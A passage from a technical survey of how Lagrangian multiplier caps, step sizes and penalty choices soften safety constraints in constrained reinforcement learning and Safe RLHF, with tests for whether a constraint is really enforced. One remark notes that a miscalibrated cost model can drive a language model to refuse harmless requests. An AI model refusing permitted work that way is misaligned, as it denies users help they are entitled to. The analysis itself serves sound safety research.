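OmniSafe's PID class shows that it can be hard to tell whether λ has a cap. A PID controller sets λ from the current violation, the accumulated violation and the recent rise in cost. OmniSafe requires a maximum penalty setting, but the code applies it only if two normalisation switches, diff_norm and sum_norm, are both off. Turning on diff_norm limits λ to 1 regardless of the maximum. If only sum_norm is on, λ has no cap. When the maximum does apply, the accumulated violation keeps growing while λ is at the cap, so λ can stay there long after the agent has returned within the limit.

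The library's versions of FOCOPS and CUP take all their multiplier settings, including any cap, from a configuration. For PPO-Lag, SafePO's documentation shows a call without an upper bound on the multiplier, and FSRL has no argument for setting one. Either library could still set a bound inside its code.

Six papers are also in this group, two of which constrain something other than safety. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) keeps a robot's policy close to demonstrated behaviour, and its average multiplier rises above 1 before settling near 0.3. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) requires a policy to improve on one trained with heuristic rewards. *EigenSafe* (2025) reports that its multiplier grows large enough to enforce the safety constraints, which suggests any cap was harmless there.

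*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) plots the multiplier for one task. The remaining two entries are baselines. *RECREG* (2026) starts its Lagrangian baseline's multiplier at 10 or 100, and *PIGDreamer* (2025) compares its method with LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm that combines a multiplier with a growing penalty.

The full count follows. A dash means the evidence gives no value. The step sizes and the P3O weight for OmniSafe are the ones Belouadah and colleagues used.

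| Entry | Range of λ, or fixed weight | Dual step size | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag in OmniSafe | Zero upwards | 0.035 | No cap |
| PID Lagrangian in OmniSafe | Depends on two switches | Set by the user | Not stated |
| FOCOPS in OmniSafe | Depends on the configuration | 0.01 | Not stated |
| CUP in OmniSafe | Depends on the configuration | 0.01 | Not stated |
| P3O in OmniSafe | Weight of 20 | None | Fixed penalty |
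| PPO-Lag in SafePO | – | 0.035 | Not stated |
| CUP in SafePO | 0 to 0.2 | 0.035 | Cap without a reason |
| FOCOPS in FSRL | 0 to 2 | 0.01 | Cap without a reason |
| PPO-Lag in FSRL | – | PID gains of 0.05, 0.0005 and 0.1 | Not stated |
| *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* | 0 to 1, 10 or 30 | Equal to the cap | Cap with a stated reason |
| *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* | 0 to C, with C = 5 recommended | – | Cap with a stated reason |
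| *Goal-Oriented Bundle Management and Flow Control for Deep-Space Communications via Reinforcement Learning* | Zero upwards | η divided by a scale | No cap |
| *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* | Zero upwards | β/√K | No cap |
| Belouadah and colleagues | Zero upwards in the algorithm | 0.035 | No cap |
| Yang, Wang and colleagues | Slope of at most τ | None | Fixed penalty |
| Sun, Jiang and colleagues | Weight of σ | None | Fixed penalty |
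| Baseline in *RECREG* | Starts at 10 or 100 | 0.01 | Not stated |
| *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* | – | – | Not stated |
| *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* | – | – | Not stated |
| *EigenSafe* | Above zero | – | Not stated |
| LAMBDA in *PIGDreamer* | Starts at 0.000001 | – | Not stated |
| *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* | – | Adam, rate not given | Not stated |

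At least three of the 13 papers plot the multiplier during training or use. O3SRL compares caps only up to 10 and includes no uncapped run, unlike the original FOCOPS paper.

### Caps that exist and caps that bind

A cap is binding if it stops λ from reaching the value needed to enforce the constraint. Of the four explicit caps, SafePO's was binding in the one run that GoodEureka described. O3SRL's was binding at 2 on some tasks, but apparently not at the recommended 5. The in-context method's caps weren't binding on average, and there is no evidence either way for FSRL's default. Treating all four as softened constraints would therefore overstate the problem.

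Counting only explicit caps misses ceilings that come from the step size. In *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, each update adds β/√K times the violation to the multiplier λ, where K is the number of training episodes. Over K updates, λ can rise by at most β√K times the largest violation, so quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles the ceiling. With β = 0.001 in the toy problem, the ceiling is 0.75 for 100 episodes and 7.5 for 10,000.

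The deep-space method divides each violation by a scale before updating λ. As stated in the paper, this leaves the limit itself unchanged, but it lowers the ceiling on λ by the same factor. With a scale of 25 and a step size of 0.01, 100 updates in the toy problem could raise λ to at most 3 instead of 75.

PPO-Lag in SafePO allows a higher λ. It updates λ with Adam, which moves λ by about the learning rate at each update under a steady violation, whatever the violation's size. A standard run of 10 million steps with 20,000 steps per update has 500 updates, so λ can reach about 17.5. For a run of one million steps, OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* recommends 2,048 steps per update, which keeps the count at about 500. Keeping 20,000 steps per update in the shorter run would leave only 50 updates and, at the same learning rate, limit λ to 1.75, which is too low for the toy problem.

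The settings *PIGDreamer* uses for LAMBDA may imply a much lower ceiling. The penalty coefficient starts at 0.000000005 and has a growth setting of 0.00001. If the coefficient grows by that fraction at each gradient step, it takes about 69,000 steps to double and 1.9 million to reach 1.

Some methods change the update rule without capping the multiplier. *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* uses the median of the last eight measurements, because the multiplier's gradient tended to explode. A large violation in one or two of the eight measurements barely affects the median, so λ may hardly respond to rare failures.

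*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* adds a second signal to the multiplier update, based on a vision-language model's rating of how dangerous the scene is. When λ settles at a positive value, this signal has in effect moved the limit. If it contributes −5 on average in the toy problem, the agent settles at a cost of 30, even with no cap on λ. The effect was negligible in the paper's experiments, where the final cost was 40.2 with the extra signal and 40.7 without it.

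### Why papers and libraries differ

Libraries reuse one multiplier class for many algorithms, but a paper usually describes the settings for only one. If someone builds FOCOPS from OmniSafe's class, which has no cap by default, and copies only the policy update formula, their version will lack the original cap. FSRL keeps the original cap but uses a different default limit.

The effect of a learning rate on the multiplier λ also depends on the optimiser, which OmniSafe lets the user choose. With a learning rate of 0.035 and a steady violation of 75, Adam raises λ by about 0.035 per update, while plain gradient steps raise it by 2.6. If a paper reports the learning rate but not the optimiser, readers can't tell how fast λ changes, and so can't work out any ceiling it implies.

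FSRL's PPO-Lag policy class has an infinite cost limit unless the user sets one. With that default, the agent has no constraint, whatever the range of λ.

### Why the count gives no rate for the field

The 13 papers are a convenience sample found by searching for multiplier settings, so papers that discuss the multiplier in detail are probably overrepresented. The entries are also not independent. Belouadah and colleagues, for example, ran all their baselines in OmniSafe, and a single default in that library can affect the results of many papers.

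The totals also depend on what counts as one method. OmniSafe offers Lagrangian versions of six algorithms, which count as one entry here because they apply the same method to different base algorithms. Counting them separately, and assuming that none sets an upper bound, would raise the uncapped share from 4 of 22 (18%) to 9 of 27 (33%). The multiplier's range is unclear for half of the 22 entries, so the number with an explicit cap could be from 4 to 15.

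## Softened constraints in the safety training of language models

Developers commonly train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers to the same prompt, a network (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the language model learns to write answers with high reward scores. Limiting harm requires another network, the cost model, which scores how harmful an answer is. The language model is then the policy, its average reward score is the return J_R, and its average harm score is the cost J_C.

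In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) say they were the first to combine RLHF with safe reinforcement learning. They started from Alpaca-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Crowdworkers marked each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a cost model on the safety labels and harmlessness rankings to score harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below.

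### From every answer to the average

Dai and colleagues first state the problem with a limit on every answer: maximise the average reward, with a cost of at most 0 for every prompt and every answer the model might give. They consider this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they replace it with a limit on the average, J_C ≤ d. The limit d was 0 in the first of their three training rounds and −3 in the other two. (In the paper, d has the opposite sign.)

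Averaging loosens the requirement more here than in the robot tasks, where an unsafe step scores 1 and a safe step scores 0, however safe it is. Harm scores can be negative, so very safe answers can offset a harmful one. Suppose nine answers score −2 and one scores +10. The average is (−18 + 10)/10 = −0.8, which passes a limit of 0, although the tenth answer may be very harmful. A limit of −3 would reject this set, but it would accept nine answers at −5 and one at +10, which average −3.5.

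Markov's inequality, which turned a limit on the average into a weak bound on single episodes, applies only to costs that are never negative. If scores can be negative but never fall below −10, a limit of −3 on the average score guarantees only that fewer than 70% of answers score above zero. A limit of 0 doesn't guarantee that any answers score below zero.

The strictness of the limit also depends on the mix of training prompts. If answers to dangerous requests average +3 and answers to everyday questions average −5, an even mix averages −1 and meets a limit of 0. With 80% dangerous requests, the same model averages +1.4 and exceeds it. Dai and colleagues changed the mix from round to round, partly by adding prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers, so the same value of d was not equally strict in each round.

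Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round of training. They judged each answer separately, so safe answers offsetting harmful ones can't explain the drop. But the prompts and the cost model also changed between rounds, so it's hard to say how much of the drop came from the constraint.

### The multiplier in Safe RLHF

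Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ. In the notation used here, the update is

λ ← λ · exp(αλ(J_C − d))

where α is the dual step size and a moving average of recent harm scores stands in for J_C. λ can never reach zero, and the larger it is, the faster it changes. In the first round, λ started at 1 with a step size of 0.01. Under a steady violation of 1, it would double in about 50 updates and pass 1,000 shortly after the hundredth. The ordinary update would take 100 updates to get from 1 to 2.

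This is an advantage if the limit needs a large multiplier, because a small step size doesn't hold λ down for long. The ceiling from step size and training length is now

λ_T ≤ 1 / (1/λ_0 − α(v_1 + … + v_T))

and it disappears once the summed violations reach 1/(αλ_0). That is 100 in the first round, 50 in the second (where λ started at 0.5 with a step size of 0.04) and 25 in the third. The disadvantage is a slow response after a long period of compliance. If λ has fallen to 0.05, a steady violation of 1 takes about 475 updates to bring it back to 1, even at the higher step size.

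Neither the paper's table of settings nor its update rule gives a maximum for λ. A copy of a training script on the model-sharing site Hugging Face sets the maximum at 5, with a starting value of 1, a step size of 0.1 and a limit of 0. The script has the copyright notice of PKU-Alignment, the team that released the Safe RLHF code, but another user uploaded this copy, so the numbers may not be the team's defaults. Its step size also differs from all three in the paper. With these settings, a steady violation of 1 raises λ to the maximum in nine updates.

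Dai and colleagues also trained models on the reward minus a constant times the cost, which gives some idea of whether 5 is enough. They tried constants of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The models lost too much helpfulness with constants of 5 or more, and too much safety with constants of 0.5 or less. This suggests that λ* was below 5 for their first-round models with a limit of 0. A limit of −3 needs a higher multiplier, but the comparison doesn't show how much higher.

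Weights of 1 and 2 also did worse than the adaptive multiplier, although Dai and colleagues tested no weights between 2 and 5. They cite Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 as an example of designers adjusting such weights by hand.

### What stays outside the division by 1 + λ

Safe RLHF divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which is harmless as long as no other term stays outside the division. Here two terms do. The first is a KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point. Dai and colleagues add half of it to the reward and half to the cost, so after the division the model maximises

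(reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ) − (β/2) · KL

The KL penalty keeps a constant weight of β/2, or 0.05 with their setting, while the weight on cost can approach but not exceed 1. So even an infinite λ makes a point of cost only 20 times as important as a unit of KL divergence. That limit is still very high, because at that ratio the optimal policy makes an answer about 500 million times less likely, relative to its starting probability, for each additional point of cost.

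The second term trains the model to keep imitating a set of example instructions and answers. Its weight was 8 in the first round, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. Its effect on safety is harder to calculate, but Alpaca-7B learned from the same examples and answered about half of the evaluation prompts harmfully, so imitating them may well make the safety limit harder to meet. If it does, λ can grow without bound while its influence on training barely increases.

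*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to models that also take images as input, using the same logarithmic update and the same division. Recording λ alone would not reveal this kind of saturation in either method.

### A fixed penalty in place of the multiplier

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) replace the multiplier update with a hinge penalty that has a constant weight λ. Three of them also ran the thermostat experiment described earlier.

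They criticise Lagrangian training for guaranteeing safety only on average, but acknowledge that their own penalty also applies to the average cost. In the code, it applies to the average of each small batch. Low-cost answers can therefore still offset a harmful one. The offsetting is less extreme because their cost model outputs a probability of harm between 0 and 1. For example, nine answers at 0.05 and one at 0.99 average 0.144, well within a limit of 0.4.

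Their theorem says that if reward scores lie between −R_max and R_max, the optimum of this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε, provided that

λ ≥ R_max/ε

This is a version of the weaker bound from the section on caps, in which the violation is at most the extra return divided by the cap. The proof also relies on an unstated assumption that the best policy within the limit has a return of at least zero. Suppose R_max = 1, λ = 1, and that policy earns −1. A policy that earns +1 with a violation of 1.9 then scores −0.9, which is higher than −1, so it is preferred even though the theorem limits the violation to 1. If returns can be negative, the extra return can be as large as 2R_max, and the required λ doubles.

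After the theorem, the paper states that "in practice we use a fixed moderate λ" and that the algorithm uses no information about R_max. The table of settings lists λ = 20 and score clipping at 50. The next table shows what a weight of 20 guarantees for different values of R_max. The last column uses the corrected bound.

| R_max | Largest violation at λ = 20, as stated | Largest violation at λ = 20, corrected | λ needed for a violation of at most 0.1 |
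|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.5 | 5 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 20 |

If the clip at 50 is the only known bound on the reward, the guarantee adds no information, because costs between 0 and 1 can never exceed a non-negative limit by more than 1 anyway. Actual reward scores may be much smaller, but someone would have to measure or restrict them before the theorem could be used to guarantee anything more.

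A weight of 20 can still be sufficient, since such certificates are often far too cautious, but the evidence has to come from experiments. When Pandit and colleagues tuned λ between 3 and 10, nearly half of the previously unsafe answers to adversarial prompts dropped below a harm score of 0.5. With λ = 30, every answer fell below 0.5, but helpfulness dropped substantially.

That drop in helpfulness is surprising, because raising the weight of a hinge penalty beyond the required value should not move the optimum. One possible cause is noise. The penalty acts on every batch whose average happens to be over the limit, so a higher weight rewards the model for keeping a larger margin below it.

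Another possible cause is the sign of the limit. The settings list limits of −0.4 and −0.5, and the paper's formula subtracts the limit from a cost that is never negative. Taken literally, the formula makes the violation at least 0.4, so the penalty always applies. Training would then maximise reward minus 20 times cost, and the limit would have no effect. If the code instead adds the number, as the formula in Safe RLHF does, the limits are a more plausible 0.4 and 0.5. The paper's formula and settings alone don't show which of these problems the code solves.

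### What the experiments with the fixed penalty found

Pandit and colleagues changed both the cost model and the penalty, and tested the two changes separately. They trained four models and gave each the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, a public test made up of attempts to get harmful answers from a model. Human evaluators and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, judged the answers.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe (human) | Safe and helpful (human) | Safe (WildGuard) |
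|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Lagrangian | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Lagrangian | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Fixed hinge | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The new cost model alone raised the share of safe answers by 14 percentage points, and the hinge alone raised it by 10.5. Together they raised it by 34.5 points, more than the sum of their separate effects. The pattern was similar on the researchers' own prompts, where the share rose from 64.0% to 93.6%. In comparisons on 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred the new method to Safe RLHF 59.5% of the time for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness, counting each tie as half a win.

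It's less clear that the shape of the penalty explains the hinge's share of the gain. The paper's learning rates, clipping ranges and imitation weight match those in the Hugging Face script almost exactly. If the Lagrangian baseline also used that script's maximum penalty weight of 5, its penalty was at most a quarter as strong as the hinge's, and a higher maximum might have closed part of the gap. An optimised Lagrangian with a maximum of 20 solves the same problem as a hinge with a weight of 20. However, the hinge applies its full weight from the first violation, which may matter when training makes only one pass through the data.

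Pandit and colleagues make a partly convincing case against the old cost model. They argue that rankings can outweigh safety labels. If people keep ranking one safe answer as worse than an even safer one, the ranking pushes its score up, perhaps above zero and into the unsafe range. In their example, five answers per prompt are enough for this to happen, but the example counts each safety label once per answer, however many comparisons include that answer. The loss that Dai and colleagues print includes both answers' labels in every comparison, so the labels gain weight as fast as the rankings. With this loss, if the safer answer scores −0.9, as in the example, the other settles at −0.45, which still counts as safe.

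On 1,000 test answers from the Safe RLHF data, Pandit and colleagues found that the old cost model recognised all 534 unsafe answers but also marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe, an accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies between 85% and 96% for their cost models. A mismatched cut-off could produce such a difference, since Pandit and colleagues' examples list the old model's scores as numbers like 0.70 and 0.80, apparently on a different scale from the original.

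The effect of a limit on harm scores depends on how the cost model scores answers. If it scores most safe answers above zero, a limit of 0 is much stricter than it looks, and the language model may have to refuse harmless requests to meet it. If the cost model misses harmful answers, the multiplier that weights the harm penalty falls while the language model keeps producing them.

### Restricting the multiplier from the start

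In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the bound on the multiplier λ part of the problem instead of adding it later for stability. They treat constrained training as a worst-case problem, in which the policy must do as well as possible against the worst multiplier in a bounded set. They show that this worst-case problem is equivalent to the constrained one if a strictly feasible policy exists and the set contains at least one optimal multiplier.

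The condition is slightly too weak because it allows the set to contain only λ*, which would turn the objective into a fixed weighted sum. To exclude ties like those at a cap of exactly λ*, the set should be an interval that starts at zero and ends strictly above λ*. Liu and colleagues' example, a sufficiently large set around zero, meets this stricter condition if "sufficiently large" means that the set extends above λ*.

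Another gap in their convergence theorem for this kind of training is that it assumes the objective is strongly concave in the multiplier λ, meaning that it curves downwards by at least a fixed amount. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so it has no curvature. Multiplier decay would provide the curvature but cause a lasting violation of the constraint.

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters, using 10,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data. They tracked a weighted sum of the helpfulness and harm terms, and this sum fell during training. This supports their claim that the algorithm converges, but the sum could fall even if the harm score stayed above its limit. Results from a model this small are also weak evidence about commercial systems, as are those from the experiments with 7-billion-parameter models.

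### Limits on single examples

Several recent methods try to account for the worst answers, which can be missed when only the average is constrained. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of them. HC-RLHF replaces the limit on expected cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates its answers.

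Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, come closest to imposing the per-answer limit that Dai and colleagues gave up. They fine-tune a model to stay close to a helpful but unsafe one while meeting two requirements. The probability of a refusal must be above one threshold for every unsafe training prompt and below another for every safe prompt. The second requirement prevents the model from meeting the first by refusing everything.

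Each training example has its own multiplier. If each of the ten answers in the earlier set had a limit of 0, the multipliers for the nine answers at −2 would fall to zero. The tenth multiplier would keep rising until its answer changed, however safe the other nine were.

Hounie and colleagues also add a quadratic penalty, which turns the method into an augmented Lagrangian. For an example with violation v and multiplier λ, the pressure on the model to reduce the violation is λ + 2αv, where α is now the strength of the quadratic term. The 2αv part applies immediately, before the multiplier has had time to grow. This helps when the program updates a multiplier only when its example comes up, because each multiplier then gets just three updates in three passes through the data.

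Strict limits on every example can be impossible to meet, for instance when a label is wrong. Hounie and colleagues therefore let each limit loosen by an amount u and add a penalty of βu². At the optimum, u equals λ/(2β), where λ is the limit's multiplier. With β = 10, an example whose multiplier settles at 2 may exceed its limit by 0.1. As β grows, the limits approach their original values. Multiplier decay produces the same quadratic softening, but here the designer chooses it explicitly and can see which examples needed it.

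Hounie and colleagues report that the method reduced the largest violations while mostly preserving performance in tests on safety, deciding when to call software tools, and ranking search results. But the limits apply only to prompts in the training data. A multiplier can't rise in response to an example that training never included, so the model still depends on generalisation for new prompts.

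## How to test whether a constraint is really enforced

In reported results, a penalty that happens to keep the cost at the limit looks the same as a constraint. Telling them apart requires changing something that affects them differently. The table shows the cost that the toy agent (return 20√c, limit 25) chooses under five objectives, first in the original problem and then after each of four changes.

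| Change | No cap | Cap of 4 | Cap of 2 | Cap of 1.5 | Fixed weighted sum, weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 25 | 25 | 44.4 | 6.25 |
| Rewards multiplied by 1.5 | 25 | 25 | 56.25 | 100 | 14.1 |
| Limit lowered to 16 | 16 | 16 | 25 | 44.4 | 6.25 |
| Cap or weight doubled | – | 25 | 25 | 25 | 1.6 |
| Safety term deleted | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The cap of 2 equals λ*, so nothing looks wrong in the original problem, and doubling the cap changes nothing. Multiplying the rewards by 1.5 raises λ* to 3, and lowering the limit to 16 raises λ* to 2.5. Both values are above the cap, so the agent exceeds the limit.

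It makes sense to start by reading the logs of a finished run, which takes almost no compute. Changing the rewards, the limit or the cap takes at least one more training run. Deleting the safety term usually takes the most compute, because a fair comparison needs several runs with the term and several without it.

### Reading the logs

You can catch most saturated multipliers with three numbers: the share of updates with λ at its cap, the average violation during those updates, and the average of λ(J_C − d) over the last few per cent of training.

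The product of λ and the violation (cost minus limit) should be close to zero once training has converged, because then either λ is zero or the cost equals the limit. With λ capped at 1.5, the toy agent ends with a product of 1.5 × 19.4 = 29.2. A clearly negative product, such as the −11.8 from the one-way multiplier that stuck at 2.25, means that the penalty is stricter than the limit requires. The product can also be near zero despite a large violation if λ has barely moved, so the violation should be reported too.

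Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove a bound that can serve as another check. With the plain update and no cap, the average of J_C − d over T updates is at most

(λ_T − λ_0)/(ηT)

Without a cap, every unit of excess cost increases λ. A cap discards some of those increases, so the inequality can fail. Over 100 updates with a step size of 0.01 and a cap of 1.5, the right-hand side is 1.5, but the toy agent's average violation is 20.6. Someone with only the logged costs and multipliers could conclude that something was holding λ down.

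This formula doesn't apply to optimisers such as Adam, but one can still recompute the multiplier from the logged costs and compare it with the logged λ. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* did this and found that the two agreed to within 0.0000007. It then repeated the calculation without the extra danger signal that its method adds to the multiplier update, which changed λ by at most 0.00036 across 189 runs. This replay tests a component without any new training, but it assumes that the costs would have been the same without that component. If removing the component changed λ substantially, the assumption would fail because the policy would have behaved differently.

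Logs can't show a ceiling that acts after the program records λ, such as separate clipping of the cost gradient. Conclusions drawn from them may also be wrong if the logged cost estimate is inaccurate.

### Rescaling the rewards

Multiplying every reward by 1.5 doesn't change which safe policy is best, but it raises the return from each unit of cost by half. In the toy problem, if the constraint works, λ rises from 2 to 3 and the cost stays at 25. If λ is capped at 2, the cost rises to 56.25, the point where 15/√c has fallen to 2.

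Scaling the rewards by larger factors measures the safety margin. With a cap of 4, the cost stays at 25 up to a factor of 2 and then starts to rise, so the cap must be twice λ*. The test doesn't require knowing λ* in advance. Dividing an explicit cap by the same factor has the same effect on the optimum, but scaling the rewards also tests ceilings that don't appear in the settings. It also makes other kinds of softening worse. With multiplier decay of strength ε = 1, for example, the toy agent's cost rises from 26.9 to 27.8.

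A step size for the multiplier λ that is adequate at one reward scale can be too small at another. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, scaled rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 on a navigation task with a cost limit of 25. When they rescaled the cost gradient so that the multiplier's settings no longer depended on the reward scale, training went almost identically at all three scales. Without this rescaling, the optimal multiplier λ* must grow by the same factor as the rewards, and in the run with a factor of 10, λ had not reached its full value when training ended.

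The test fails if the code normalises rewards or advantages, because normalisation cancels the factor before it reaches the policy. The cost then stays at 25 whether or not the cap has any margin. This problem is visible in the logged multiplier, which stays at 2 instead of rising to 3. Applying the factor after normalisation avoids it.

### Lowering the limit

Changing the limit still works as a test when rewards are normalised. If the limit drops from 25 to 16, a constrained agent should follow it, while an agent whose λ has saturated stays where it was. Raising the limit is a much weaker test, because at a limit of 36, λ* is only 1.67, and an agent with λ capped at 2 would pass.

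Resuming from a finished run with the lower limit may avoid the need for another full training run. If λ is already at its cap, lowering the limit changes only a constant in the objective, so it should not affect the policy.

Spoor and colleagues provide the data for a large limit test, though they set out to compare ways of choosing the multiplier. They carried out 2,480 training runs on eight simulated tasks. Of these, 2,000 were the fixed-multiplier runs described earlier. In the other 480, they compared a fixed multiplier, the ordinary gradient update and a PID update at two limits per task, with ten seeds each. (A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices, so each seed gives a separate training run.) On the four navigation tasks the limits were 25 and 10:

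| Task | Gradient, limit 25 | Gradient, limit 10 | PID, limit 25 | PID, limit 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 19.9 | 9.6 | 23.4 | 4.1 |
| Goal | 25.5 | 9.1 | 30.8 | 27.5 |
| Button | 26.7 | 7.8 | 24.9 | 15.6 |
| Push | 25.4 | 8.9 | 20.4 | 10.7 |

In the Goal task, lowering the cost limit by 15 reduced the cost by 16.5 with the gradient update but by only 3.4 with the PID update. The PID agent kept a return of 22.3 at the lower limit, while the gradient agent's return fell to 6.6. The PID agent would look more than three times as good if we compared only returns.

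The limit of 10 was feasible, since both the gradient update and a fixed multiplier met it. The stated maximum for the PID multiplier was 100, which sounds generous, but the settings imply a much lower ceiling. Training lasted 35 million steps with 20,000 steps per update, which makes 1,750 updates. The violation at the end was 17.47, and the integral gain, which plays the role of the step size, was 0.0001. A constant violation of that size would add

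1,750 × 17.47 × 0.0001 ≈ 3.1

to the multiplier. The proportional term adds less than 0.01. Reaching 100 at this rate would take about 57,000 updates.

This is a rough estimate from the published settings and the final cost, not a logged value. λ would have ended higher if the cost was well above 27 early in training, and at about 4 if the integral started from the stated initial value of 1. Because Spoor and colleagues rescale the gradients to give reward and cost equal influence at λ = 1, the estimate isn't comparable with a λ* in raw units. They also tested fixed multipliers up to 10 with the same rescaling, and one of them met the limit. The PID multiplier may therefore have been too low, but confirming this would require a longer run or a larger integral gain.

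Across the 16 combinations of task and limit, the average cost exceeded the limit in 4 cases with the gradient update, 7 with the PID update and 7 with a fixed multiplier. These counts make the methods look worse than they are, because an active constraint is supposed to put the cost exactly at the limit. Random variation alone would therefore put even a perfect method slightly above it about half the time.

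The size of the excess and its uncertainty are more informative. If the printed standard deviations describe variation between the ten seeds, a 95% interval lies entirely above the limit in two of the four gradient cases, with excesses of 2% and 7%, and in three of the seven PID cases, with excesses of 23%, 56% and 175%. The gradient update seems to enforce the limits reasonably well, while the PID update with these gains clearly fails on some tasks.

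### Raising the cap

Doubling the cap on the multiplier is the most direct test of whether it is too low. If the cost falls, the cap was binding. If the cost was already at the limit and stays there, the cap was high enough for this task and this limit. Both patterns appeared in the FOCOPS cap sweep, depending on the robot. Removing the cap is a less clear test, because an unbounded multiplier can raise the cost by destabilising training.

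*Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning* (Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues, 2026) reports such a check for a heat pump that had to keep a simulated house within a comfortable temperature range. One of the controllers repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the house instead of learning a policy. Raising its penalty weight from 100 to 1,000 changed its energy use by only 0.7%, so a weight of 100 was already nearly enough to enforce the temperature range.

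The stated cap on λ may not be what limits it. In the Goal task above, λ probably never got near 100, so raising the PID maximum from 100 to 200 would have had no effect. If λ is below its cap and still rising when training ends, increasing the step size or training longer is a better test.

### Removing the safety term

An ablation retrains the agent without one component to see what that component contributed. It can't show that a limit is enforced, because removing the safety term raises the toy agent's cost to 100 whether the original cost was 25 or 44.4. But it does reveal safety terms that have no effect and limits that the agent would have met anyway. Stooke and colleagues plotted unconstrained agents to check for such limits.

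*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* reports the costs mentioned earlier, 40.2 with the extra danger signal and 40.7 without it, from an ablation on a simulated racetrack with barriers and a cost limit of 25. The researchers ran each version with three seeds, then compared the difference with those from all 20 ways of dividing the six runs into two groups of three. Half of these gave a difference at least as favourable to the signal, so p = 0.50. Even if every run with the signal had had a lower cost than every run without it, p would have been 1/20 = 0.05. With five runs per version, there are 252 ways to divide the runs, and the smallest possible p is 0.004.

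So the ablation alone couldn't have shown whether the signal had a small effect. The replay of the logs is stronger evidence that it had none. The signal's contribution to the update never exceeded 0.005, while the typical difference between cost and limit was about 15.

The ordinary multiplier had a much larger effect. It ended with a cost of 40, compared with 269 for plain PPO, which has no safety term, although some of plain PPO's other settings also differed. A cost of 40 is still well over the limit of 25.

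The two versions must have the same settings apart from the deleted term. The racetrack study had two sets of PPO-Lag baseline runs, which differed in the number of policy updates, the multiplier's starting value and the seeds. Their average evaluation costs were 10.7 and 108.6, so the new method, at 22.1, looked worse than one baseline and far better than the other.

The code should also pass the seeds to the random number generators. Shmueli and Shperberg disclose that their code never did this and used the seed number mainly as a label. Two runs with the same seed number are then independent, so comparing them pair by pair has no advantage.

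Finally, a lower cost may only mean that the agent does less. In 1,000 evaluation episodes on the racetrack, no agent completed any of the seven stages. Across six methods, average cost had a correlation of 0.98 with distance travelled, though two of the methods account for much of that correlation. An agent that stands still passes every test of cost, so results need to include task progress alongside violations.

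### Why a limit is missed

A violation that survives these tests can have several causes, and a higher cap fixes only one of them.

| Cause | Typical pattern | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| Cap too low | λ sits at the cap, and doubling the cap lowers the cost | Keep raising the cap until the cost stops falling |
| Slow multiplier | λ is below its cap and still rising at the end | Increase the step size or train for longer |
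| Infeasible limit | λ reaches every cap, and the cost levels off above the limit | Train on cost alone, or look for any policy that meets the limit |
| Poor optimisation | A large λ doesn't lower the cost, though a safe policy exists | Start from the safe policy, or bring in the penalty later |
| Biased cost estimate | The logged cost meets the limit, but new episodes don't | Compare the estimate with the raw cost |

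An infeasible limit can look much like a cap that is too low, as it did in Liebeskind and colleagues' heat pump study. The learning agents had a discomfort limit of zero, and λ was capped at 100. In all ten runs, λ ended at 100 with the limit still broken. But no policy could have brought the expected discomfort to zero, because an episode could begin outside the comfortable range and the house had no cooling. λ could therefore only rise, and it would eventually have reached any cap, so the choice of 100 helped determine how much energy the agents used.

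Infeasibility doesn't explain all of the violation, though. Agents trained with a fixed weight of 100 had 3.8 and 5.2 kelvin-hours of discomfort per test episode, depending on the base algorithm. The corresponding Lagrangian agents had 7.5 and 12.6, even though their multipliers had also reached 100.

One possible reason is that Liebeskind and colleagues tuned the two groups differently. For the fixed-weight agents, they looked for settings that minimised energy plus 100 times the discomfort. For the Lagrangian agents, they looked for the lowest energy use among settings with no more discomfort than a conventional thermostat controller, which had 59 kelvin-hours of discomfort on the test episodes. The training objective had a discomfort limit of zero, but they used this much looser limit to choose the settings.

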